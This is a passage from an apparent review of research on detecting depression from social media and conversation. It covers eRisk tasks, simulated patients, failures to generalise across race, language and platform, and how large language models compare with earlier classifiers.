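A sentence was relevant only if it was about the symptom and gave information about the writer's own state. It could be relevant even if it showed that the writer did not have the symptom. For the item on sleep, "I've slept like a log all week" would be relevant, but "Sleep is so important for students" would not.

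There were too many sentences to judge by hand (17.5 million), so the organisers used pooling, a standard method in search engine research. They first collected the top five sentences for each symptom from every entry and used judgements of these to rank the entries provisionally. They then took the top 50 from the 20 best entries. Three assessors, one with training in psychology and two computer scientists, judged each sentence independently and saw the sentences before and after it.

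According to the published counts, each assessor made 11,042 judgements across the 21 symptoms. At least two assessors found the sentence relevant in 6,117 cases, and all three did in only 3,410. Agreement depended heavily on the symptom. All three accepted 300 of the 517 candidates for suicidal thoughts but only 33 of the 553 for the feeling of being punished, which people seldom state outright.

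The best entry, from a team at the University of Lisbon, combined fine-tuned models, text similarity and a commercial language model. On average, almost nine of its top ten sentences were relevant by majority vote, but only five by unanimous vote. Its average precision was 0.354 by majority and 0.269 by unanimity, so its lists either contained many more irrelevant sentences further down or missed many relevant ones. Some of the sentences counted as errors may in fact be relevant, since sentences that no assessor has read normally count as irrelevant.

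A team from Ben-Gurion University kept only sentences with first-person pronouns, which raised the share of relevant sentences in its top ten from 65% to 77%. The word "I" was useful as a sign that a sentence was about its writer, whether or not depressed people use it more often.

The task pools sentences from 9,000 people and rewards finding the clearest statements of a symptom, whoever wrote them. A clinician would want to know whether a particular person has the symptom, and that person may mention it once, in passing, or never. In 2026 the organisers applied this design to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), using the 18 symptoms of the Adult ADHD Self-Report Scale. According to CLEF's *eRisk* page, a sentence still counts as relevant if it gives information about the writer's state, whether or not the writer has the symptom.

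### Interviewing simulated patients

The users in the tasks on posts and sentences are real people, but the conversational task, which began as a pilot in 2025, uses personas simulated by language models. A system chats with each persona, then estimates its BDI-II total and names up to four main symptoms.

For 2025 the organisers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build 12 personas, each based on a real user's history. Three clinical psychologists helped to design the personas, interviewed draft versions and rated how human and how clinically plausible they seemed. Each persona's instructions included a life story, a way of speaking, a BDI-II score and the symptoms it should show. No person had filled in a questionnaire, so the correct answers were the scores and symptoms the three clinicians agreed on after reading the user's data.

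The best 2025 entry had a closeness of 0.93, which means an average error of about four and a half points. It put seven of the 12 personas in the correct severity band and identified 29% of their main symptoms. The organisers described the top systems' severity estimates as "near-perfect", which is too generous, because even the worst entry scored 0.73 on the same scale.

The 2026 task had 20 personas, made by fine-tuning a small Llama model, and systems were not allowed to ask directly about depression. The winner's closeness was again 0.93, with 11 of the 20 personas in the correct band. Systems were still weak at naming symptoms. Gong and Guecha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026*, describe an entry that came third on closeness, at 0.91, but identified only 19% of the main symptoms, the same rate expected from picking four of the 21 symptoms at random. It also gave a score of about 20,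 which is moderate, to a persona whose true score was 6, which is minimal.

These tests let researchers compare interviewing methods cheaply on identical simulated patients, without putting anyone at risk. They can show that one system covers more symptoms than another, or needs six messages instead of 12, but not that it would recognise depression in a person. A persona's symptoms come from its makers or its training text, and an interviewer trained on similar text may find them easier to recognise than a real patient's. Real people may also hide things out of shame or fear of losing a job.

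The personas gave inconsistent answers. When Gong and Guecha's system asked one whether it had been harder on itself than usual, it said no in one session and yes in another. To smooth out such differences, the researchers interviewed each persona 20 times with their final system and submitted the three results closest to the consensus. Patients would remember earlier interviews, and most would not agree to 20 of them.

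## Do the markers and models work for other people, languages and platforms?

Language markers, and the models that use them, often work much less well for new people, in new languages or on new platforms. On Facebook, use of "I" rose with depression among White Americans but not among Black Americans, and studies in Chinese, Korean and Romanian found it to be of little use as a marker. Some models with AUCs above 0.98 on posts like those they were trained on have dropped to about 0.6 on posts from other sources.

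Such a drop can have several causes, which call for different fixes. People in the new group may express depression differently, so the marker is missing from their writing. The data sets may also label depression differently. If one counts people as depressed because of their PHQ-9 scores and another because a tweet sounded sad, a model that is right by the first standard will often be wrong by the second. Or the model may have learned to rely on a topic that happened to be more common among the depressed people in its training data.

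A cue can predict depression in one dataset without being a real marker of it. If 40% of the depressed users in a training set mention university, compared with 10% of the control users, that cue alone gives an AUC of 0.65 (0.5 plus half the difference between the two shares). On a platform where both groups mention university equally often, its AUC is 0.5, even if depressed users express their depression in the same way there.

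### Black and White Americans on Facebook

The best evidence that groups express depression differently comes from the United States. For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) recruited adults through the survey company Qualtrics. Participants filled in the PHQ-9, stated their race and agreed to share their Facebook status updates. The researchers paired Black participants with White participants of similar age and gender, for a total of 868 people, about three quarters of them women.

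Across the whole sample, people with higher PHQ-9 scores had higher I-usage, as in earlier studies. But this association held only among White participants, while I-usage among Black participants stayed level as severity rose. Black participants used first-person singular pronouns more often overall than White participants, and their I-usage varied about as much from person to person, so a lack of variation can't explain the missing association.

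The team also looked at 23 topics that expressed negative emotion and correlated with PHQ-9 scores. Five of them correlated with depression severity only among White participants: not belonging, self-criticism, worthlessness, feeling like an anxious outsider, and despair. For the other 18, the researchers found no significant difference between racial groups, although such differences are harder to detect than the correlations themselves.

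They then trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores from the posts of one group and tested them on held-out people from both groups. Some models used words, short phrases, LIWC categories and topics, and others used embeddings from BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| Features | Training group | White participants | Black participants |
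|---|---|---|---|
| Words, categories and topics | White | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Words, categories and topics | Black | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| BERT embeddings | White | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| BERT embeddings | Black | 0.161 | 0.058 |

A correlation of 0.392 explains about 15% of the variance in severity, and 0.132 explains less than 2%. With 434 people in each group, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.31 to 0.47 and 0.04 to 0.22 respectively, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The model trained on Black participants did better on White participants than on Black ones (0.204 against 0.126), but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

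Rai and colleagues suggest several reasons why the models did so badly on Black participants. One is that European Americans tend to see themselves as independent individuals, while Black Americans may have a dual sense of self, so the word "I" may not signal the same self-focus. That could explain the result for pronouns, but the models could also draw on many other words. Another is that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in things the study did not measure, such as tone of voice. Rai told Penn Today, her university's news site, that perceived stigma may keep Black users from showing signs of depression on social media, or that a model may need more data to learn the patterns. Each model trained on only about 350 people, which was enough to find the pattern among White participants, but a weaker or more varied pattern would need more people to detect.

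Black participants' higher overall use of "I" can't explain the low correlations, because adding the same amount to every Black person's score changes neither the ranking within the group nor the correlation. But if the model used a single threshold for everyone, it would flag more healthy Black people than healthy White people.

Differences in the labels are also unlikely to explain the gap, at least if those differences are due to noise. Noise shrinks a correlation in proportion to the square root of the reliability, so for noise to cut it from 0.392 to 0.132, the PHQ-9 would have to be about one ninth as reliable among Black participants as among White participants.

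The study covered only two racial groups and one platform. Matching made the groups similar in age and gender, but they may still have differed in income, education or what they used Facebook for. Rai and colleagues therefore went too far in writing that their matching ruled out other variables.

### Who is missing from the standard Twitter data?

An earlier paper, *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021), found a similar pattern with different labels. It examined Twitter users from the CLPsych 2015 data and from Multitask, a larger collection that partly overlaps with it. The labels in both came from stated diagnoses. The first had 475 depressed users with at least 100 tweets each, and the second had 1,400. Each had as many control users as depressed users.

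Nobody had recorded the users' race, so the team inferred it from their wording with a classifier that was right 82% of the time on its own test data. They kept only users it classified with at least 95% confidence. Compared with estimates that combined the demographics of US Twitter users with national depression rates, both collections had too many women and White people and too few Hispanic people. The 2015 training data contained no Hispanic men.

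Because the minority groups were small, the researchers combined Asian, Black and Hispanic users into one group. They trained a logistic regression model on words, embeddings, LIWC categories and topics. On the 2015 data, the model's F1 was 0.77 for White women, 0.76 for men of colour and 0.41 for women of colour. On the Multitask data, its F1 was lowest for men of colour, at 0.45, and highest for women of colour, at 0.91.

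Aguirre and colleagues concluded that the classifiers did worse on people of colour. But the group with the worst score in one collection had the best in the other, which suggests small, unrepresentative samples more than a stable difference in language. The published confidence intervals are narrow, about 0.01 either way for women of colour in the 2015 data, but they describe the average over 100 random redraws of the same users, so they don't measure how much the score would change with new users.

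The evidence on pronouns is easier to interpret. The team counted tweets with a first-person pronoun, singular or plural. In the 2015 data, depressed people of colour posted no more of these tweets than control users of colour did. In Multitask, the same was true of men of colour. This agrees with the Facebook study, which used PHQ-9 scores instead of stated diagnoses, so the result probably isn't due to a fault in one kind of label. A classifier that infers race from wording, and keeps only the confident cases, selects people whose writing fits its model of their group, which could exaggerate the differences between groups. But the results were similar when the researchers inferred race from users' names, and when they used separate tweets to infer race and depression.

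Such errors can also distort estimates for whole populations. Aguirre and colleagues cite a study in which Twitter classifiers found more depression among Black and Hispanic people than among White people. The two national surveys they cite found either no difference or more depression among White people. Surveys have faults too, but a model that treats "I" as a sign of depression would find more depression among Black users if they write "I" more often for other reasons.

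### Languages that can leave out "I"

An English sentence normally needs a subject, but many other languages let speakers drop it. In Romanian, "nu pot să dorm" means "I can't sleep". The verb form *să dorm* shows that the speaker means "I", but a program that counts pronouns would find none.

*Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 789 users of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Participants filled in the CES-D questionnaire, and the researchers collected their posts from the month before. The researchers added features one at a time for as long as the predictions improved, and this procedure did not select the first-person singular. Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that depressed people often leave out the subject in Weibo posts, and that Chinese speakers also use first-person pronouns to show closeness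 to the person they are talking to.

The word "I" was one of 30 features, out of 117, that correlated significantly with depression scores before the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Only two remained significant afterwards, and "I" was not one of them. With 789 people, a feature needed a correlation of about 0.125 to pass the corrected test, so the correlation for "I" must have been between roughly 0.07 and 0.125. If it was positive, as it usually is, it was close to the pooled estimates of 0.10 and 0.13. Words for mental pain, from a Chinese suicide dictionary, had the highest correlation, at 0.19.

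The Korean study of bipolar disorder is weaker evidence about pronouns than it appears. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* had no Korean version of LIWC, so it translated the transcripts into English by machine and counted the English words. English requires subjects, so the software must have supplied many pronouns that the patients had left out. The study's counts of "I" therefore partly reflect the software's guesses, and nobody checked the translations by hand. Other language features were still useful after translation. A model using language alone separated interviews with moderately or severely depressed patients from the rest with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.54 for age and sex.

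*Linguistic markers for major depressive disorder* (Trifu, Nemeș and colleagues, 2024) compared recordings of 62 patients with major depression and 43 people without it in Romania, each talking for about five minutes about something they enjoyed. Typical I-usage was 5.15% for patients and 5.59% for the others, a difference that was not significant. The researchers point out that Romanian speakers often express "I" through the verb. But a study this small would miss a difference the size of the pooled estimate (*d* = 0.26) about three times out of four.

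The Romanian patients were also older and less educated than the comparison group, typically 54 years old with 12 years of education, against 35 with 16 years. The researchers adjusted for sex and education but left age out because it was too closely tied to education. The abstract wrongly states that patients mostly used the plural "we", when the results show that they used it less than the others (0.14% against 0.54%). The findings on emotion are closer to those in English, with patients using fewer positive words and more negative ones.

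### From one platform to another

Platforms differ in who uses them, how long the posts are and what people write about. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained depression classifiers on one platform and tested them on others. Performance fell substantially. They also found several unreliable cues in the data that can lead researchers to overestimate a classifier's performance. More recently, *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures* reported an F1 of 0.918 on pooled posts from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook, but performance dropped consistently when models were applied to a different platform. A high score on pooled data is therefore weak evidence that a model will work on a platform outside the pool.

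In a test from August 2026, performance dropped sharply when models were given posts from other sources. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained four neural networks to sort posts into normal, depression, anxiety and stress. The 35,556 training posts came from Kaggle, a data-sharing site. The AUCs were 0.983 to 0.987 on held-out posts from the same collection, but 0.596 to 0.611 on Twitter posts and 0.637 to 0.685 on Reddit posts. The Reddit range leaves out one network that had already trained on the Reddit data.

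The networks were also far too confident on Twitter. Their calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was about 0.06 on the original collection and about 0.5 on Twitter. One network labelled 46% of the tweets correctly, with an average confidence that may have been as high as 97%. Labelling every tweet "normal" would have been right 44% of the time.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the platform, because neither test set had mental health labels. People had labelled the posts for emotions, and Pall and Yadav relabelled sadness as depression, fear as anxiety and anger as stress. A tweet such as "So sad the series is over" would therefore count as depression, and a network that sensibly called it normal would be marked wrong.

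Pall and Yadav argue that the labels did not cause the drop, because it was about as large when they merged the categories in other ways. But merging categories doesn't change the emotion labels underneath, so this check can't rule out the labels as a cause. Length matters too, since the training posts averaged 118 words, the Reddit comments 14 and the tweets 19. The result shows that a model can fail badly on a new kind of text with a new kind of label, but not how much the text and the labels each contributed.

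Some models have transferred better. *StressRoBERTa* (2025) describes a model trained on Reddit posts about depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress that reached an F1 of 82% on tweets about stress. Stress is a broader target than depression, and much of what people write about the three conditions is also about stress.

A model can fail on later posts, just as it can on another platform. In 2015, Maryland's topic model associated depression with One Direction, a cue that would weaken as the band's fans grew up. Labels also go out of date, so Harrigian and Dredze re-examined users from the 2015 data more than five years after those users had stated a diagnosis. If a model scores worse on somebody's later posts, the language may have changed, or the person may have recovered.

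### Sports banter with symptoms

*Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (Rizwan, Nabergoj and Demšar, July 2026) traced a failure to its source. The researchers wanted to compare how people with ADHD and autistic people write about depressive symptoms. They trained a classifier on 1,379 Reddit sentences in which a psychologist had marked one or more of the nine DSM symptoms. Its macro F1 was about 0.9 on held-out sentences. They then applied it to 1.28 million tweets by 792 people who had stated a diagnosis of ADHD or autism.

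A separate program was supposed to remove irrelevant tweets first, but it let almost everything through. The classifier then gave high symptom scores to unrelated tweets, including sports banter. A tweet like Ana's complaint that the referee needs glasses could have counted as a symptom. When the researchers checked samples by hand, only 9% to 13% of the flagged tweets contained any symptom language.

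This happened because every sentence in the training data contained at least one symptom, so the classifier never had to recognise a sentence without any. The Reddit test couldn't reveal the problem, because all of its sentences contained symptoms too. When a tweet did describe a symptom, the classifier's top choice was correct in 40 of 50 cases. People on Twitter evidently describe symptoms in much the same words as people on Reddit, so differences in wording were not the main cause.

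The poor filter also changed the study's findings. Autistic users wrote more about suicidal thoughts than users with ADHD, but the difference was only about half as large with the original filter as with the improved one. Researchers who had checked the classifier only on Reddit would have reported the smaller difference.

The manual check was limited to 150 tweets, all coded by one researcher. His first labels agreed poorly with a language model's (kappa 0.28), mostly because he had marked tweets as symptoms when they were sad in tone or about someone else. He then settled the disagreements himself.

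### Which remedies have helped?

The table gives the remedies that researchers have tested with numbers. The measures differ, so the gains are not comparable with one another.

| Remedy | Source | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on a few hundred posts from the new platform | Pall and Yadav | AUC | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Recalibration on the same posts | Pall and Yadav | Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
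| Better filter and stricter thresholds | Rizwan and colleagues | F1 in two samples | 0.22 and 0.16 | 0.55 and 0.68 |
| Equal numbers from each demographic group | Aguirre and colleagues | F1 for men of colour | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Chinese dictionaries on culture and suicide risk | Lyu and colleagues | Correlation | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Training on Black participants' posts | Rai and colleagues | Correlation for Black participants | 0.132 | 0.126 |

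Further training on only 625 labelled Reddit posts or 286 tweets made the networks much better at ranking posts on the new platform. Some of the gain may have come from learning the new labels, not the new platform. The two highest AUCs, 0.961 and 0.925, came from networks that had already trained on emotion data, which for the second network came from the same Reddit collection. The other results were between 0.77 and 0.86. Each figure comes from a single run.

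Recalibration makes a model less sure of itself without making it better at telling people apart. The software divides the network's raw scores *z* by a number *T* before turning them into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}(z / T)$$

With two categories and raw scores of 4 and 0, the network gives the first category a probability of 98%. With *T* at 8, a typical value for the Twitter posts, that probability falls to 62%, and the network still picks the same category. Someone who reads the probabilities would be less misled, but the AUCs barely changed, so the ranking of posts would be almost as poor as before.

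Rizwan and colleagues improved their filter by adding a language model instructed to ignore idioms, reactions to entertainment and statements about other people, and by raising the scores a tweet needed to count as a symptom. About half of the flagged tweets then contained symptom language. The improved system was still less precise for autistic users than for users with ADHD in the two larger samples (0.29 against 0.47, and 0.33 against 0.42).

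Rebalancing the training data made the results fairer, but mainly by lowering scores for every group except men of colour. With equal numbers from each group, the F1 on Multitask fell from 0.84 to 0.69 for White women, from 0.83 to 0.68 for White men and from 0.91 to 0.82 for women of colour, while it rose by 0.03 for men of colour. Matching the groups to national depression rates worked better, raising the F1 for men of colour to about 0.55 and lowering it for the other groups by between 0.04 and 0.09. In a separate test on the 2015 data, adding more users of any group improved results for the under-represented ones, so some of what a model learns carries over between groups. But with equal numbers of training users, errors were still more common for people of colour.

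The gain from Chinese dictionaries is less certain. Lyu and colleagues chose features by how much they improved the predictions, and they don't report using a separate group of people to choose them. More dictionaries also meant more chances to pick features that worked only by luck.

Another approach is to base detection mainly on symptoms. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* describes detectors that depend, to varying degrees, on signs of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms. They transferred between three social media data sets substantially better than a standard BERT-based classifier. This is a sensible way to keep detectors from relying on topics such as boy bands instead of symptoms such as poor sleep and guilt. It can't help if people don't write about their symptoms, which Rai and colleagues raised as one possibility for Black Facebook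 users.

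## Do large language models detect depression better than earlier methods?

Large language models usually do better, but the size of the gain depends on how researchers use them. In a 2025 comparison, a language model sorted Reddit posts by condition with 80% accuracy after further training and 68% when researchers only gave it instructions, compared with about 65% for an older system. On another data set, eight of nine language models beat classical classifiers without any training on the task, but smaller networks trained on the task did best.

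Large language models spread quickly in this field. Macky Aleagha and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of depression detection from 2021 to 2025. Seventeen used large language models or related networks such as BERT, and only four used traditional machine learning. In 2023 researchers began using ChatGPT to assess people's posts, with moderate success. MentaLLaMA, a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained to explain each label in writing, followed soon afterwards. In 2024 the Mental-LLM project found that open models with further training could outperform much larger GPT models given only instructions.

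### Ways of using a language model on posts

The simplest way to use a large language model for this task is to give it a post and ask which condition, if any, the post suggests. Researchers call this zero-shot prompting because the prompt contains no labelled examples. Few-shot prompting adds a few labelled posts to the prompt. With retrieval, software chooses those examples separately for each post. For Ana's "Cancelled on everyone tonight, told them I had a cold", it searches a labelled collection for the most similar posts and adds them to the prompt.

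Fine-tuning adjusts a model's internal weights by training it on thousands of labelled posts, so that its answers match the labels more often. To save computing power, researchers often freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

A language model can also mark the symptoms in each post and leave the decision to a simple formula or a smaller classifier, or label a large collection of posts once so that a cheaper model can learn from them. The systematic review *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026) describes models that write synthetic posts to enlarge small data sets. The evidence for synthetic text is mixed. In a study of empathy in counselling conversations (*Proceedings of the 10th Workshop on Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology*, 2025), adding artificial dialogues to the training data raised F1 by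 up to 10%, but replacing the real data with them made no substantial difference.

### Instructions, examples or further training?

*A Systematic Evaluation of LLM Strategies for Mental Health Text Analysis* (Kermani, Perez-Rosas and Metsis, CLPsych 2025) compared four approaches, all using the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The study used 54,412 Reddit posts in four categories (depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and suicidal thoughts) and kept 10,882 of them for testing.

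| Approach | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Precision for depression | Recall for depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 80% | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Instructions only | 68% | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Two examples per category | 45% | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Retrieval of similar posts | 56% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

Fine-tuning did 15.3 percentage points better than the older system, which relied on hand-made sentiment and topic features. With instructions alone, Llama 3 did only about three points better than that system, although it had not been trained on these posts.

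Oddly, examples made the answers worse. In Kermani and colleagues' results, the model's precision with examples was at least 0.64 in every category, yet its accuracy was 45%. This is possible only if it gave no valid category for at least 30% of the posts, so much of the failure may have come from answers in the wrong format. Kermani and colleagues suggest instead that the examples, which they picked at random, introduced conflicting patterns.

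The retrieval figures are inconsistent. Accuracy in a task like this is a weighted average of the four categories' recalls, and the highest recall was 0.53, so accuracy can't have been the reported 56%. Accuracy also depended heavily on what the search found, and was 64% with highly relevant posts and 31% with poor ones. The researchers used one simple instruction for each approach, and better instructions might narrow the gap with fine-tuning.

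### Against smaller models and classical methods

Gulino and Petrucci (2026), in *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, gave nine language models a harder task. The models had to identify which of eight emotions, such as hopelessness, loneliness or worthlessness, each post in a collection of about 6,000 Reddit posts expressed. The researchers compared the models' scores with published scores for systems trained on the same collection. The table gives some of these scores. Micro F1 pools the decisions on all eight emotions, so common emotions count for more than rare ones.

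| System | Trained on the task? | Precision | Recall | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Yes | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | Yes | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| BERT | Yes | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| BART | Yes | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | No | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | No | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Samantha-Mistral, 7 billion | No | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

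BERT and BART, a similar network from 2019, are far smaller than Gemma 3 but scored higher because they had learned how these particular annotators applied the eight labels. Gemma 3 scored within 0.05 of BART without any labelled posts, which matters to anyone who can't afford to collect labels. Samantha-Mistral, a version of Mistral adapted for psychological conversation, did worse than the original.

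Those results concern single posts. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *WPG-MoE*, tested the classification of whole users in three collections: a Chinese one, an older Twitter one and the 2025 eRisk data. They first used a large commercial model, Qwen3-max, to label 909,794 posts by the depressed users. The labels covered, among other things, which PHQ-9 symptoms each post showed, how strongly, and whether the writer mentioned a diagnosis or treatment. They then used these labels to train a small model, which does not need them once trained. It selects roughly an eighth of a person's posts, those closest in meaning to short descriptions of the PHQ-9 symptoms, and classifies the person mainly from these.

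The table gives each system's F1 on held-out users from the collection it was trained on. DORIS is an earlier system in which a language model marks symptoms and summarises the course of a person's mood for a simpler classifier. The pattern matcher looks for phrases that express PHQ-9 symptoms and feeds them to a small neural network.

| System | Chinese | Twitter | eRisk 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
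| Pattern matcher | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| DORIS | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| mDeBERTa (a smaller network), fine-tuned | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Li and colleagues' method with mDeBERTa | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Li and colleagues' method with Qwen3.5 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The fine-tuned language model clearly beat the fine-tuned smaller network, but it was no better than the pattern matcher overall. The smaller network overtook the language model once it used Li and colleagues' method of choosing and combining posts, so this method mattered about as much as the choice of model. Removing the large model's notes lowered F1 from 0.76 to 0.69 on Twitter and from 0.74 to 0.67 on eRisk.

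Some of the new method's leads are small. On the Chinese data, it scored 0.749 and another older system scored 0.744. The eRisk test had only 92 users, about ten of them depressed, so detecting one more depressed user would raise recall by about ten percentage points. The new method's lead of 0.03 over the pattern matcher on that test is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

The detectors in all these comparisons were open models of modest size. The strongest commercial models of late 2026 are far more capable and may do better from instructions alone, but they would still score well only if their answers matched the labels.

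### Users who leave little evidence

An average score can hide large differences between users. Li and colleagues had annotators read the posts of 360 depressed users from the three collections and group the users by the kind of evidence in their posts. In total, 170 (47%) openly stated a diagnosis or treatment, and 96 described symptoms repeatedly over time without naming an illness. Another 23 had only a few intense posts in an otherwise unremarkable history, 45 were mixed cases, and the annotators could not classify the remaining 26. The researchers then tested how well six detectors separated each group from the same 1,800 control users. The detectors did best on people who stated a diagnosis or treatment and worst on those with only a few intense posts.

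That order is plausible, because a detector that averages over hundreds of posts will dilute three alarming ones. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers used F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve, which both fall when affected people are rarer in the test. Suppose a detector finds 70% of the people in every group and wrongly flags 5% of the controls, which is 90 people. Its F1 would be 0.63 for the 170 users who state a diagnosis and 0.25 for the 23 with sparse evidence, although it is equally good at finding both. Across the four groups, the smaller the group, the harder it appeared to detect. The area under the ROC curve for each group would have shown whether the smaller groups really are harder to detect, because it doesn't depend on how rare they are.

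### Are the models detecting depression?

Language models have the advantage of using context. They can connect "I used to love Sundays" with a loss of pleasure, which a count of emotion words would miss, and they can tell a writer's own feelings from a friend's. Nobody has to list the relevant phrases in advance. The gains over classical methods are good evidence that using context helps. However, the models still learn to predict the same labels as earlier methods did, from the same kinds of people.

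In Kermani and colleagues' data, the label seems to be the forum where somebody posted. One of their sample posts in the suicide category is by a person worried about a friend, so a model that correctly classified the writer as not suicidal would be marked wrong. Sorting posts by forum is also easier than finding depressed people, since everyone in the data was already writing about mental health.

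When users are labelled as depressed because they stated a diagnosis, a language model may simply be detecting those statements. RSDD leaves out posts about mental health for this reason. Li and colleagues kept them, and the component of their method that handles such disclosures received the largest weight in training. By their annotators' count, a detector that flagged exactly the users who mentioned a diagnosis or treatment would have a recall of 0.47. These mentions are also easy to overlook in a data set. When the team checked the Chinese collection, they found that 399 of the 2,277 depressed users listed as not having disclosed their depression had openly done so.

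A model's training text may also have included the test posts. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2024) lists several common test sets of Reddit posts that anyone can download, including one that grades the severity of depression in 3,553 posts. If a post's label is the name of its forum, a model trained on Reddit may have learned the post and its label together. According to *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023), outsiders can rarely find out whether a given data set was in a model's training text, and ChatGPT has reproduced parts of well-known tests. A model with a true accuracy of 60% that had memorized the answers to a fifth of the test would score 68%.

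The best protection is to test on posts written after the model's release. Gulino and Petrucci ran Gemma 3 on 469,692 Reddit posts, some newer than the model, but the posts were unlabelled, so the pair could not measure its accuracy.

### Models that see too many symptoms

With instructions alone, Llama 3 found 84% of the depression posts in Kermani and colleagues' test but labelled 42% more posts as depression than the test contained. Fine-tuning cut the excess to about 3%. Samantha-Mistral marked 61% more emotions than the human annotators did, and Gemma 3 about 5% more. Even Qwen3-max, the large model Li and colleagues used to take notes, reported symptoms in about 16% more posts than the human readers did.

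Gulino and Petrucci point out that high recall suits screening, where missing somebody is the worse mistake. The trouble begins when software adds the marks up. Their severity index gives each emotion a weight:

$$S = \text{anger} + \text{cognitive dysfunction} + \text{emptiness} + \text{loneliness} + \text{sadness} + 2\,(\text{hopelessness} + \text{worthlessness}) + 3\,(\text{suicide intent})$$

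Each emotion counts as 1 if the model marks it and 0 if not. A post that scores 5 or 6 is "moderate", and one that scores 7 or more is "severe". (The highest possible score is 12, although the paper gives 13.) Suppose Ana writes, "I'm no use to anyone and that isn't going to change." Worthlessness, hopelessness and sadness give her post a score of 5. If the model also marks loneliness and emptiness, which she hasn't mentioned, her post becomes "severe".

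The researchers modelled the index's four severity bands on the PHQ-9, but they did not compare its scores with anyone's questionnaire answers. The index rated about 43% of posts in a depression forum as severe, compared with about 3% in an anxiety forum. Posts scoring above 7 mentioned suicide more often than others, which the researchers took as support for the index. But that result follows from the formula, which gives suicide intent the largest weight.

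### Have clinicians checked the explanations?

No clinician checked written explanations in any of the three comparisons above, though such explanations might make a detector more useful to a doctor than a score alone. Kermani and colleagues asked their model only for a category, and Gulino and Petrucci asked theirs for true-or-false marks. Li and colleagues had graduate students in computer science check Qwen3-max's notes, but told them not to make clinical judgements. The model's ratings of symptom strength agreed with the students' final ratings about as well as two students agreed with each other (weighted kappa 0.70 against 0.69).

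The closest evidence from clinicians is about labels. Aich and colleagues, also in the 2025 CLPsych proceedings, used data that clinical annotators had labelled on five variables, from 644 people with bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or neither. Smaller fine-tuned models matched the clinicians better than larger commercial ones, which gave wrong labels on the more specialised clinical judgements. The CLPsych tasks since 2024 have scored summaries mainly by how closely they resemble those of trained annotators. Even a convincing explanation may not give the reason for a model's label, because the model generates the explanation as more text and can write one just as fluently for a wrong label.

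### Posts written with AI help

People increasingly use language models to polish their writing, which may change the markers that detectors rely on. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. All three used fewer first-person pronouns than the original writers. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes to style by 32% overall but did not reverse them. If depressed people use such tools as often as everyone else, the use of "I" would fall in both groups and might still separate them. If one group uses them more, the tools would create or hide a difference between the groups.

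Other markers may survive rewriting better. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, tested how well classifiers could infer personality from essays before and after rewriting. The average F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.60, and guessing would score 0.51, so the classifiers lost more than a third of their advantage over chance. But the correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words barely changed, at 0.19 in the originals and 0.20 in the rewritten versions. Sourati and colleagues warn that rewriting could make depression harder to detect, but they did not measure this.

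*LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) came closest, with a test of distress in people's written reactions to news stories. After polishing by four different models, a trained classifier still ranked writers by distress with 86% to 101% of its original success. But polishing by Llama 3.1 made the calmest writers appear more distressed by 0.61 standard deviations and the most distressed writers by 0.27. A detector with a fixed threshold would therefore raise more false alarms. If scores followed a bell curve, a threshold that flagged 10% of calm writers would flag about 25% after a shift of 0.61. Llama 3.1 removed every first-person pronoun from only 5% of the messages that had any, which is compatible with van Nuenen's result, since a message can lose just some of its pronouns.

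Machine-written text may still be rare in the forums that matter most here. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, searched for it in Reddit comments from 2022 to December 2024. Its share reached 8.5% in one month in a forum for teenagers but was minimal in SuicideWatch and a general mental health forum. Their method counted only long comments that were almost certainly machine-written, so it would have missed most posts that a person wrote and a model tidied up. Many more people also use these tools now than when the data were collected.

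## What would the error rates mean if a whole population were screened?

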